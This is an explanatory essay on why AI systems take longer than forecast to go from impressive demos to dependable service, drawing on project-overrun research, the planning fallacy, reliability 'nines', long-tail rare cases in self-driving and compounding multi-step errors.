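# Why the last stretch from impressive demo to dependable AI system takes longer than forecast

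## What is the claim, and what would count as late?

AI systems often work in a demonstration years before anyone can rely on them for real work, and forecasters have often underestimated that interval. Self-driving cars are the familiar example. Programmers were joking about a similar pattern in ordinary software decades ago. Whether the pattern holds for AI in general is less clear, because many AI abilities have arrived sooner than experts expected.

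The best-known joke comes from Tom Cargill of Bell Labs. Bentley's magazine column *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science* (September 1985) printed it as the "Rule of Credibility", and programmers now call it the ninety-ninety rule. The first 90 percent of the code takes up the first 90 percent of the development time, and the last 10 percent takes up "the other 90 percent", for a total of 180 percent. A team that planned ten months of work could truthfully report after nine months that it had written 90 percent of the code, exactly on schedule, but it would be only halfway through, with nine months left. Its overrun (actual duration minus the estimate, as a share of the estimate) would be 80 percent.

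The column includes a possible reason for this from Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University. She said that less than 10 percent of a program's code does what the program is ostensibly for, and the rest handles input and output, data checks and other housekeeping. A demonstration mostly shows the ostensible purpose. These numbers come from a joke, and Bentley told readers to take all the sayings with a grain of salt.

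Hofstadter's law is a stronger claim than Cargill's rule. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The law is that a task always takes longer than you expect, even after you have allowed for Hofstadter's law. Read literally, Cargill's rule lets you correct an estimate by multiplying it by 1.8. Hofstadter's law rules out any such correction, since people who know that they run late and add a margin will still run late. His example was computer chess. Early forecasters expected a machine to become world champion in ten years, and ten years later that still seemed more than ten years away. The *Ninety-Ninety Rule* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, includes a bleaker saying, which it credits to the early British computer scientist Douglas Hartree. According to this saying, the time remaining on a project tends towards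 a constant, so the end never gets any closer.

Chess also shows the danger of trusting such laws too far. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a program would be world champion within ten years, and it took forty. Hofstadter erred in the other direction when he speculated in the same 1979 book that no program that played only chess would ever beat everyone, and that doing so would need general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which had hardware specialised for chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hofstadter later told a room of Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong", according to an account by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that appears in the online discussion *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*.

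### Demo, dependable and nine

A demo shows a system under conditions, inputs or runs that its builders chose, often with a person ready to step in. A dependable system fails rarely enough, and mildly enough, that people can rely on it in its real setting without checking each result. Engineers have used a very similar test for years. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". By this definition, one failure does not make a system undependable, and what counts as acceptable varies with the job. The paper also keeps an older wording, service that "can justifiably be trusted", which requires evidence as well, since a system might fail rarely enough for some time before anyone has grounds to believe that it does.

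Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90 percent success is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.9 percent is three. For a failure rate *f*, the number of nines is −log₁₀ *f*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls progress from one nine to the next the "march of nines".

A hypothetical AI assistant books travel correctly 90 percent of the time and handles 1,000 bookings a day. Its builders demonstrate it by making three bookings on stage.

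| Correct bookings | Nines | Chance that all three stage bookings succeed | Wrong bookings in service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 | 73% | 100 a day |
| 99% | 2 | 97% | 10 a day |
| 99.9% | 3 | 99.7% | 1 a day |
| 99.99% | 4 | 99.97% | 1 every ten days |

At one nine, the demo goes perfectly almost three times in four if the builders pick the trips at random, and more often if they pick trips they have already seen the assistant handle. In service, the same assistant sends 100 customers a day a wrong ticket. The difference between the first and last rows of the table would be obvious to customers but hard to see in a demo.

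How many nines are enough depends on how serious a failure would be. A travel firm might accept three if the typical mistake is booking an aisle seat instead of a window seat, but would want more if it is booking a non-refundable flight on the wrong day. The US Federal Aviation Administration has a far stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026), which works out to nine nines for each hour in the air.

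Even the number of nines leaves out a lot, because it is an average. Rabanser and colleagues also measure consistency. They run each task many times, take the share of runs *p* that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. Two travel assistants could both be 90 percent accurate but differ in consistency. One always fails on the same tenth of trips, say those with more than two stops, and never on the rest. It scores 1, and customers soon learn to book those trips themselves. The other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any trip. It scores 0.64, and customers have to check every booking. Rabanser and colleagues also ask whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. If an assistant handling 1,000 bookings could flag the 100 doubtful ones, a clerk would have to check only those. A single successful demo is not evidence that a system is accurate, consistent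 or able to recognise its likely failures.

### Capability, deployment and safety milestones

"AI is late" can mean that any of at least three kinds of milestone was missed. A capability milestone is the first time a system does something, such as reaching a benchmark score or booking one trip without help. A deployment milestone is the point at which a system does a job for real users at an accepted failure rate. A safety milestone is a stated goal, with a deadline, for making AI systems safe or showing that they are. An example would be a promise by the travel assistant's developer to show by the end of next year that no fraudulent website could trick the assistant into spending a customer's money.

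Forecasts of when a dependable system will arrive and of how long the last stretch will take can miss in different directions. Suppose forecasters expected the first demo of an automated travel agent in 2030 and dependable service in 2033, but the demo came in 2024 and the service in 2030. The last stretch took six years instead of three, yet customers got the service three years early. So capabilities that arrive ahead of forecast do not refute the claim, which is about the length of the last stretch, and a long last stretch does not prove that dependable AI is far away.

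*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is an April 2025 debate between the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan about how fast AI could move into ordinary life. Narayanan recalled that when OpenAI released GPT-4, everyone expected agents that could send emails and book flights "within a week" because they thought the only problem was capability. He calls what they overlooked the capability-reliability gap.

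Cotra agreed that the gap exists but disputed the usual explanation for it. In her view, one or two capabilities are still below human level, above all the ability to notice and correct one's own errors, and a system that acquired them might become reliable without years of data collection. Narayanan agreed that the gap doesn't logically have to close slowly, but he thought a long wait was more likely. If Cotra is right, the last stretch is partly a capability milestone that nobody has labelled as one, and the record of older products, which could not correct themselves, would be a poor guide to how long it will take.

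### Undependable, or only slow to spread?

A product can also be missing from daily life for reasons unrelated to its failure rate. The travel assistant might reach four nines and still go unused because the law requires a licensed agent to issue tickets, because it costs more to run than a clerk does, or because people prefer the clerk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on work with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan separates such cases with a distinction from the study of innovation, in which invention yields new methods, innovation turns them into products, and diffusion spreads the products. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement of the thesis, describes "a long causal chain" between gains in capability and effects on society.

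The last stretch from demo to dependable system is part of innovation. It ends when a buyer with no legal, financial or habitual reason to hold back could use the system without checking its work. Later adoption is diffusion, and counting it as part of the delay makes the engineering look slower than it was. Wide use doesn't prove dependability, because people can adopt a tool long before it is dependable if its mistakes do little harm. Narayanan finds AI tools that write research reports more useful than shopping agents, and he attributes this to the consequences of errors, since unlike a purchase, a report involves no costly action.

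However, the two stages overlap. Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn the rare cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, in which case slow adoption also slows progress on reliability. Cotra replies that training on games, code and simulations might transfer well enough to skip much of this. Narayanan agrees that such transfer would count against his view.

### Whose date?

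A system is late only relative to a forecast date, which might come from the people building it, someone promoting it, or an outsider with no stake in it. Each source has its own bias.

Builders are prone to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take despite knowing that similar tasks ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would submit. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took 55.5 days on average, about 64 percent longer, excluding four students who had still not submitted two semesters later. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could, the students predicted an average of 48.6 days, and fewer than half met even that estimate. They had little to gain by misleading the interviewer and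 were simply mistaken, although those who predicted later dates did tend to finish later.

Honest error only partly explains why promoters miss their public promises. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) lists strategic misrepresentation first, defined as the deliberate distortion of estimates to get a project approved. A consultant told Flyvbjerg about asking an engineer why cost estimates always came out low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had attributed the same overruns to sincere optimism, and after long discussions he and Flyvbjerg agreed that both forces operate. Flyvbjerg expects optimism to dominate in small projects, and misrepresentation in large ones with a lot of money and political pressure behind them. An AI company that raises capital based on a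 promised launch date looks more like the large project. When it misses the date, outsiders learn more about its incentives than about how hard the engineering was.

Neutral forecasters have no such motive, but they can still be biased. In another study, Buehler and colleagues asked students to predict when they would finish a computer assignment, and asked 123 other students to predict the same thing about them. The students doing the work predicted 5.5 days on average, while the observers, who had seen those predictions, predicted 8.5. The work took 6.8 days, so it was late by the students' own forecast and early by the observers'. The observers were no more accurate overall. A homework assignment is very different from a driverless car, but an AI company can also miss its own launch date by a year and still launch sooner than most outsiders expected.

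### The inside view, the outside view and the reference class

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Department of Defense, sets out the standard explanation of the planning fallacy. Planners usually forecast from the details of the case at hand, which psychologists now call taking the inside view. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no strike happens and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but ten independent ones with a 5 percent chance apiece give a 40 percent chance of at least one. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the results of similar past cases, known as the reference class, such as how long those projects took. A broader class gives better statistics but a looser match to the case at hand. Some questions may have hardly any reference class. Kahneman and Tversky's example was the date of a cure for leukaemia,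 and a forecaster of advanced AI could argue that their question is another.

Kahneman and Tversky also had an explanation for Hofstadter's law. People who pad an estimate start from their original number and stay too close to it, so the padding is rarely enough. Remembering past delays is not enough to fix this. Buehler and colleagues had some students write down how their earlier assignments had gone. These students, who typically finished a day before the deadline, still made predictions that were too optimistic. The bias disappeared only when the experimenters made students connect that record to the new task. Even then, predictions were typically off by as much as before, but they were as likely to be too late as too early.

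An outside view depends on a good sample of past projects, and memory supplies a poor one because late projects are easier to recall. Flyvbjerg's list includes availability bias, the tendency to overrate the likelihood of whatever comes easily to mind, such as the Sydney Opera House, which opened ten years after its planned date. Teams write retrospectives about projects that went badly and reporters revisit broken promises, but neither group writes about software that shipped on schedule. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected, which leaves about a third that were not late and that people don't tell stories about.

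Cancelled projects distort the count the other way. They never get a finishing date, so a list of launches leaves them out, just as the thesis average left out the four students who had not submitted. An AI product that its maker quietly drops would also be missing from the record of delays. It is safer to collect forecasts when people make them and follow up every one.

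## How far do construction and software projects overrun, and why?

Large construction and IT projects have left the best record of estimates set beside outcomes, because someone has to approve a budget before the work starts. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher, has spent more than twenty years collecting these records. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compare 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. They divide each project's actual cost by the estimate at the final investment decision, when the owner commits to building, and they strip out inflation. Twelve of the 23 types give a fair idea of the range:

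| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Bridges | 61 | 26% | 21% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
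| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Some rows in the table are based on few projects, such as the 41 solar farms. Actual overruns are probably worse than those in the table, because the sample includes only projects with good written records, and organisations that keep them tend to be better managed.

Only 5,596 of the 11,011 projects, about half, went over budget. A better-known figure from the same database, 91.5 percent, counts projects that went over budget, over schedule or both. It comes from the 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review in strategy+business. If the two samples are similar, roughly two projects in five kept to their budgets but finished late, so budget figures alone would leave out much of the delay.

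IT and nuclear power projects both have high average overruns, but large overruns are normal for nuclear plants, while a minority of extreme cases raises the IT average. More than half of nuclear plants go over budget by at least 50 percent. Only 18 percent of IT projects do that badly, but their average overrun is 447 percent, according to strategy+business. Those projects alone add about 80 percentage points to the overall IT average of 73 percent, so the other 82 percent must have come in slightly under budget on average. Someone planning a reactor should therefore expect to pay far more than the estimate, while someone planning an IT system will probably pay about what they expected, with a small chance of a disastrous overrun.

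### Solar farms and nuclear plants

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the ranking to modularity. A module's parts depend heavily on each other but only weakly on parts of other modules, so problems in one module tend to stay there. A solar farm repeats modules at every scale, with cells making up panels, panels making up arrays and arrays making up the farm. A crew that has mounted a thousand panels knows how long the next one will take, and can replace a faulty panel without redesigning the ones around it. Most nuclear plants are custom-designed, and a change to one system can force changes to several others.

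Repetition also lets the whole industry learn. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of total production, while nuclear plants have generally become more expensive as countries built more of them. The Olympics may be the extreme case of failing to learn, because each new host city starts almost from scratch. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026) puts the Games' average overrun at 159 percent, with 720 percent for Montreal in 1976 and 266 percent for Barcelona in 1992.

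To test the idea, Flyvbjerg and colleagues classed solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines as "modular natives" and compared them with the other 19 types. The mean overrun was 12 percent for the modular group and 54 percent for the rest. The test is weaker than these figures suggest because there is no accepted measure of modularity, and the researchers chose the top four types from a table they had already sorted by overrun. The modular group was therefore bound to have a low mean overrun. Pipelines make up 437 of its 612 projects, and roads, which the researchers left out, overran by only one percentage point more than pipelines. IT projects make up just over half of the comparison group, and without them that group's mean overrun falls to about 33 percent.

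The contrast between solar farms and reactors doesn't depend on the grouping, and modularity could plausibly explain it. But solar farms are also much quicker to build, so prices, regulations and politicians have less time to change. Flyvbjerg and colleagues themselves say nobody should fully accept the theory on the basis of one dataset.

### The typical software project and the tail

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 IT projects, most of them at US public agencies, with an average cost of $167 million. The mean cost overrun was 27 percent. One project in six was a "black swan", and these projects went 200 percent over budget and almost 70 percent over schedule on average. The black swans add 33 points to the mean cost overrun, so the other projects must have come in about 8 percent under budget on average.

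Their opening example is the clothing company Levi Strauss, which planned to spend less than $5 million on replacing its computer systems and took a $192.5 million charge against earnings. The charge includes damage to the business, so it isn't comparable with the cost overruns in the table. The company couldn't fill orders during the switchover and shut its three US distribution centres for a week. Overrun datasets don't record such losses, which can be much larger than a project's budget.

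*Overspend?* (2013) reports that the typical public-sector IT project spent exactly its budget but took 24 percent longer than planned. It also reports that half of these projects had faced budget cuts averaging 75 percent over the previous four years. Some projects may stay on budget by delivering less, and cost data can't distinguish them from projects that went well.

The largest study of software costs is *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), which covers 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from private firms. The researchers asked 367 firms for data and 29 agreed, including consultancies that supplied records from many clients. The rest came from US government agencies through freedom of information requests. The researchers had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The median project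 cost what was estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns, but projects cost 1.8 times their estimates on average. The largest overrun was on a small job to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much.

Adding this one project to the 2011 sample would raise that sample's mean overrun from 27 to 46 percent. A few projects can therefore account for most of the difference between the two studies' averages, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

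Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the ratio of actual to estimated cost, *x*, fits a power law among the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimates. In a power law, the frequency of an outcome falls as a fixed power of its size, much more slowly than in a bell curve. The density of these projects is proportional to *x*^−2.3, so the chance that one exceeds *x* is (*x*/2)^−1.3. About 41 percent of them should cost more than four times the estimate, and 5 percent more than twenty times.

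A power law with exponent α has a finite mean only if α is above 2, and a finite variance only if α is above 3. At 2.3 the mean is finite but the variance is not, so averages vary widely even between large samples. The mean final cost of projects that have passed some level *x* is *x* times (α − 1)/(α − 2), which at 2.3 is 4.3*x*. If a project has already cost three times its estimate, the average final cost for projects like it is thirteen times the estimate. Half of them will finish below about five times the estimate, but a few enormous overruns pull up the average.

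That factor of 4.3 is uncertain. If α were 2.1 instead of 2.3, the factor would be 11, and when the researchers resampled their data, α varied by about 0.2 either way. They conclude that the average IT overrun "does not exist", because α falls below 2 when they fit only the projects that cost more than roughly 7 to 19 times their estimates. This is too strong, because their best overall fit has a finite mean and no organisation has infinite money to lose. A safer conclusion is that the average of past projects is a poor predictor of the next one, and that future projects may go much worse than the worst so far. If α is 2.3, ten times as many projects should produce a worst case about six times as bad.

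Schedule overruns had a thinner tail than cost overruns. For the 962 projects with data on duration, α was 3.3, so the mean and variance are both finite. By the same formula, projects that have already taken twice their planned time should finish at about 3.5 times the plan on average, compared with nearly nine times the budget for projects that have already cost twice theirs. Using the fat tail in IT costs as evidence about delays therefore exaggerates the risk of long delays. Both sets of figures exclude cancelled projects.

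People also misuse these exponents. *Double Whammy* (2013), which analyses IT projects with the same 27 percent mean overrun, advises that a project 20 percent over budget at the halfway point should expect to end 540 percent over, because 20 to the power 2.1 is about 540. This forecast is meaningless because it depends on whether you write the overrun as a percentage or a decimal. Using 0.2 instead of 20 gives a final overrun of 3 percent.

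### Why software might have a fat tail

According to *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, researchers have usually blamed IT's poor record on the youth of the field, the intangibility of software, vague goals or resistance from users. None of these obviously explains why most projects do fine while a few go so badly wrong.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that the cause is dependence between components. A change to one component can force changes in those that rely on it, which can force further changes in turn. They simulated a project with 300 components that each cost one unit. About half the components had no connections, most of the others had between one and five, one had 25 and one had 75. In each of 5,000 runs, they gave a randomly chosen component an overrun of up to 280 units and passed the same overrun to everything downstream.

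An overrun of 140 units in an isolated component would raise the total from 300 to 440, or 47 percent over budget. The same overrun in the component with 75 connections would raise the total to at least 10,940, more than 36 times the budget. Across all the runs, the largest overruns fit a power law with an exponent of 2.5, close to the exponent in the real data.

The simulation shows that dependence could produce a fat tail, but the researchers built much of that result into their assumptions. They took the maximum overrun of 280 from their real data, assumed that trouble spreads at full strength and gave two components far more connections than the rest. The simulated tail also begins at about 29 times the budget, compared with twice the budget in the real data. The researchers acknowledge they have not tested the mechanism on real projects. The mechanism remains a good hypothesis and fits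 the argument about modularity, since a solar farm has few connections along which a fault could spread.

### Smaller overruns in older surveys

Software researchers had been measuring overruns for decades, and most had found smaller ones. Flyvbjerg and colleagues list several of these studies. In 89 in-house projects at 89 firms, costs ran over by an average of 10 percent, hours worked by 16 percent and schedules by 23 percent. In another sample of 72 projects, schedules ran over by 22 percent on average, but the worst overran by 525 percent. At one company, 106 projects took, on average, twice as long as estimated.

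The researchers Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold reviewed surveys of this kind in 2003 and found average overruns of 30 to 40 percent. They also conducted their own interviews about 42 projects. Teams that developed software in flexible stages overran their effort estimates by an average of 9 percent and their schedules by 10 percent. For teams that followed a fixed sequence, the averages were 29 percent and 15 percent.

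These figures are far below the best-known one, from the 1994 CHAOS report by the Standish Group, a US consultancy, which said the average software project overran its budget by 189 percent. In a 2006 review, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold argued that this was probably much too high, because comparable surveys had found far smaller overruns and Standish may have chosen projects in a way that strongly favoured failures. It was also uncertain what the figure meant. The two researchers' own 2003 review had quoted it as 89 percent, which is the overrun if 189 percent was the final cost as a share of the estimate.

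The modest overruns found in surveys are consistent with a fat tail of extreme failures. Such failures are rare, so a sample of 42 projects may include none. When managers rate overruns on a five-point scale, the ratings can't show how large an extreme overrun was. Measuring overruns in hours worked also leaves out some of the costs of failure, such as hardware and licences. It is reasonable to expect an effort overrun of around 30 percent on a typical software project, but the small surveys provide little evidence about the worst cases.

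### Where the measurement starts

The size of a project's overrun depends on which estimate you compare with the final cost. In 2006 Emirates Bank decided to rebuild part of its core banking system. During the work it announced a merger with the National Bank of Dubai, which Flyvbjerg and Budzier say doubled the size of the project. The new system went live in 2009 at a cost 18 percent above the initial estimate. If the bank had doubled its budget after the merger announcement, the same final cost would have been 41 percent below the estimate. Comparing the cost with the initial estimate helps judge the bank's forecast, while comparing it with the doubled budget helps judge the team's work.

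Researchers on public works also disagree about which baseline to use. Suppose a city approves a tram line at $400 million, signs contracts for $500 million and ends up paying $600 million. The overrun is 50 percent measured from the decision to build, but 20 percent measured from the contracts. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, a fierce critique of Flyvbjerg's work, recommend starting from the contract and say that the earlier baseline inflates overruns. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, answer that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract price is a fair baseline for judging a builder, but the city agrees to it after approving the tram, so it can't show whether the council knew what it was approving.

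A forecaster of AI systems also has to choose between measuring delays against the original plan and the revised one. If a company promises driverless taxis everywhere but launches them in just one suburb on the promised date, it is on time under its revised plan but late under its original one.

### Why estimates come out low

The planning fallacy is the simplest explanation. Buehler and colleagues' study of thesis students is good evidence that people sincerely underestimate how long their own work will take. It is weaker evidence about reactors, because a thesis is one person's work over a few weeks, while many people work on a reactor's budget over several years. Optimism also can't explain the table by itself. The people who plan solar farms are presumably about as optimistic as the people who plan nuclear plants, yet overruns average 1 percent for solar farms and 120 percent for nuclear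 plants. The size of an overrun must also depend on something about the project itself.

Other planners deliberately misstate their forecasts. The transport researcher Martin Wachs interviewed forecasters in the 1980s, and many told him that they had revised their numbers until their superiors were satisfied. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote an account of one planner who repeatedly raised the passenger forecast and cut the cost forecast for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the finished project cost more and carried fewer people than forecast, the politician blamed the planner's mistake. A planner in a later study said that "high costs reduce the chances of national funding". Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, recommended digging a hole and making it "so big, there's no alternative to coming up with the money", as strategy+business recounts.

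Testimony like this proves that deliberate understatement happens, and Wachs described the abuse as nearly universal. But the testimony can't show how much of the average overrun comes from lying, because people who agree to talk aren't a random sample of planners. It is also hard to tell a dishonest estimate from an optimistic one after both have turned out too low.

Overruns can arise even if every estimator is honest and unbiased. Suppose a job will cost $100 million, and five contractors make independent estimates that are as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of $20 million. The lowest of the five will average about $77 million. If the client always accepts the lowest bid and later pays the true cost, the average overrun will be about 30 percent. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns from the investment decision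 partly to keep underbidding out of their figures, but the same problem can occur earlier, when projects are selected. A government that funds the schemes with the best ratio of benefits to costs tends to pick those with underestimated costs. The economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau made this argument about transport forecasts in 2013.

Project managers often attribute overruns to scope change. Levi Strauss, for example, had to add work when Walmart, one of its largest customers, required the new system to connect to Walmart's. Such changes do add cost, but if nearly every project of a certain type grows, an estimate that assumes no growth is a bad estimate. The Emirates team resisted further changes after the merger, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier credit this as one reason for the project's success.

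The last explanation comes closest to the ninety-ninety rule. Parts that work separately can fail when combined, and a team usually can't find this out until late in the project. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that teams should set aside half the schedule for testing. Few of the projects he examined had planned to spend that long, but most did. Many were on schedule until system testing, so nobody knew about the delay until the delivery date was close.

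The Airbus A380 has about 98,000 cables. Partway through the project, engineers learned that the German and Spanish sites were using an older version of the design software than the British and French ones. Their configurations didn't match, and Airbus announced a six-month delay in 2005 and another the next year. Toll Collect, a German system for charging lorries, ran into similar trouble when its developers tried to combine several pieces of software. Flyvbjerg and Budzier cite an estimate that the German government lost more than $10 billion in revenue.

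Large average overruns don't by themselves show that the final stage of a project is the slow one. Most of the evidence for late integration trouble comes from case studies. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no data on when in a project the overruns appeared, so their study of 5,392 IT projects can't settle the question. In transport, Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that many projects have their largest cost overruns in the early stages, the opposite of a slow last stretch. They add that managers sometimes hide bad news for as long as they can, so the estimate rises sharply well into construction. An overrun that appears late may therefore have begun much earlier.

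### The dispute over bias

The most heated argument about causes began with a 2002 study of 258 large transport projects by Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl. Costs exceeded estimates in 86 percent of the projects, and the mean overrun was 28 percent. They reasoned that honest mistakes should make estimates too high about as often as too low. Since far more were too low, they blamed optimism and deception.

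Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called these conclusions "akin to being fake news". They argued that "error or lie" is a false choice that ignores how governments buy large infrastructure, and gave more weight to complexity and changes in scope. In *Toward a Systemic View to Cost Overrun Causation in Infrastructure Projects*, Ahiaga-Dagbui, Love and colleagues argue more broadly that the search for single causes has left the field without a robust theory.

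Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the critique contained 14 statistical errors. They said they had never treated delusion and deception as mutually exclusive, and had called them complementary explanations in 2009. They accepted that scope changes, difficult ground and bad weather raise costs. But they argued that planners know these things happen and still allow too little for them, so human bias is the root cause and these problems are symptoms of it.

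A second exchange in 2019 resolved little of the dispute. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, claimed that the evidence for the planning fallacy consisted of methodological artefacts. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, complained that the critics had quietly corrected one of the 14 errors and ignored the other 13. They also rejected Lavagnon Ika's study of 161 projects, which the critics had cited. Ika had asked supervisors to rate their projects from 1 to 7 and counted 4 and above as success, so random answers would have made most projects look successful.

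The evidence favors Flyvbjerg's view that overruns are common. Love, one of his critics, had earlier found overruns in 95 percent of 58 Australian transport projects, even when measured from the contract. The critics' best counterexample was a report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, in which only 34 percent of 542 projects overran. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that the institute had removed 56 projects with very large overruns, and that 65 percent overran in a smaller set of 51 projects whose data it had collected itself. The true frequency is uncertain and probably varies by country, but nobody in the dispute has produced good data in which large transport projects usually finish on budget.

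Flyvbjerg's case on causes is weaker. The 2002 argument assumes that honest errors would make estimates too high as often as too low. But projects with low estimates can be more likely to win approval, so even honest errors can be lopsided among approved projects (the winner's curse). His later IT data also weaken the argument. Overruns and underruns were about equally common, so the estimates would look like honest errors by the 2002 test, yet projects cost 1.8 times their estimates on average. A few disasters can produce a high average without a general habit of underestimating. If bias includes every failure to allow for a familiar problem, it will explain any repeated overrun, whatever went wrong on site.

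The critics have not shown that bias is unimportant either. Buehler's students were optimistic with no contract or change of scope to explain it, and Wachs's planners admitted to changing their numbers. Most likely all of these causes contribute, in proportions that nobody has measured and that differ between a tram line and a payroll system.

How much each cause contributes matters to anyone who wants to prevent overruns. Better statistics can correct an honest planner's mistakes, but they won't stop a dishonest planner or make two incompatible pieces of software work together. The breakdown matters less to someone who only wants a better forecast, because the outside view doesn't require knowing why past projects ran late, as long as the same causes are at work in the next one.

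## Why does each further gain in reliability cost so much?

An AI system can take years to go from demo to dependable service, even if its builders are honest and not optimistic. A demo includes few of the rare cases that come up in use, and small errors accumulate over long jobs. Builders also tend to find the most frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear.

### Rare cases

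Suppose the travel assistant that gets 90 percent of bookings right fails on 100 kinds of trip, each of which makes up one booking in a thousand. Examples might include flights across the date line and trips for passengers with only one name. A demo of three bookings has a 0.3 percent chance of including any given kind. In service, at 1,000 bookings a day, each kind comes up about once a day. Fixing one kind raises the success rate from 90 to 90.1 percent, which no customer would notice. To reach 99 percent, the builders have to fix 90 kinds.

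Roads are more varied than travel bookings. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless car company May Mobility, gives the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball, according to Tech Brew (2026). The rare situations in *nuReasoning* (2026), a driving dataset, include animals, road debris, roadworks and emergency vehicles, and these can occur together. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining or a lane is closed, have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. According to *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, this growth explains the difficulty of rare problems, which differ so much in kind that patching one doesn't fix the others.

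Many unusual things on the road don't matter to a self-driving car. A car that treats a person with a disco ball as an ordinary pedestrian will probably be fine. *nuReasoning* used an AI model to score driving clips from 1 to 10, with low scores for clips that show something unusual that doesn't affect how the car should drive.

The rare cases that matter can be very harmful. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) reports that severe accidents are concentrated in situations that make up a tiny share of driving data. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a severe crash to winning the lottery in reverse. A sample of tickets would probably include some small prizes but no jackpot, so an estimate of the average payout based on it would be too low.

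Test driving helps less when the same overall risk is spread across more kinds of danger. In slides for a NASA workshop, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2018) compares two hypothetical cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In the first, the car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal each kind about ten times, and with luck the builders would fix them all. In the second, the car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The same testing would reveal about 1 percent of the kinds, and fixing all of those would extend the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

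Koopman warns in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if real roads are like the second case, repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make a car safe enough. His slides put a question mark after the claim that real roads are like this. Builders can get some idea of whether they are by counting how many surprises are of a kind the car has met before. The billion miles would produce about 1,000 surprises in either case, but in the second only about five would be repeats of this sort.

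### Errors over many steps

If a job has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95 percent per step, a 20-step job succeeds only 36 percent of the time.

| Success per step | 5-step job | 20-step job | 100-step job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
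| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% |

When errors are rare, a job's failure rate is roughly the number of steps times the failure rate per step, so a job that is ten times longer loses about one nine of reliability, going from 99.9 percent to 99 percent, for example. A system therefore looks more reliable in a short demo than it will be on long jobs. In a guest post for VentureBeat, the engineer Nikhil Mungel considers a company that runs ten jobs a day, each with ten steps. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, about one job fails every day, while at 99.9 percent, about one fails every ten days.

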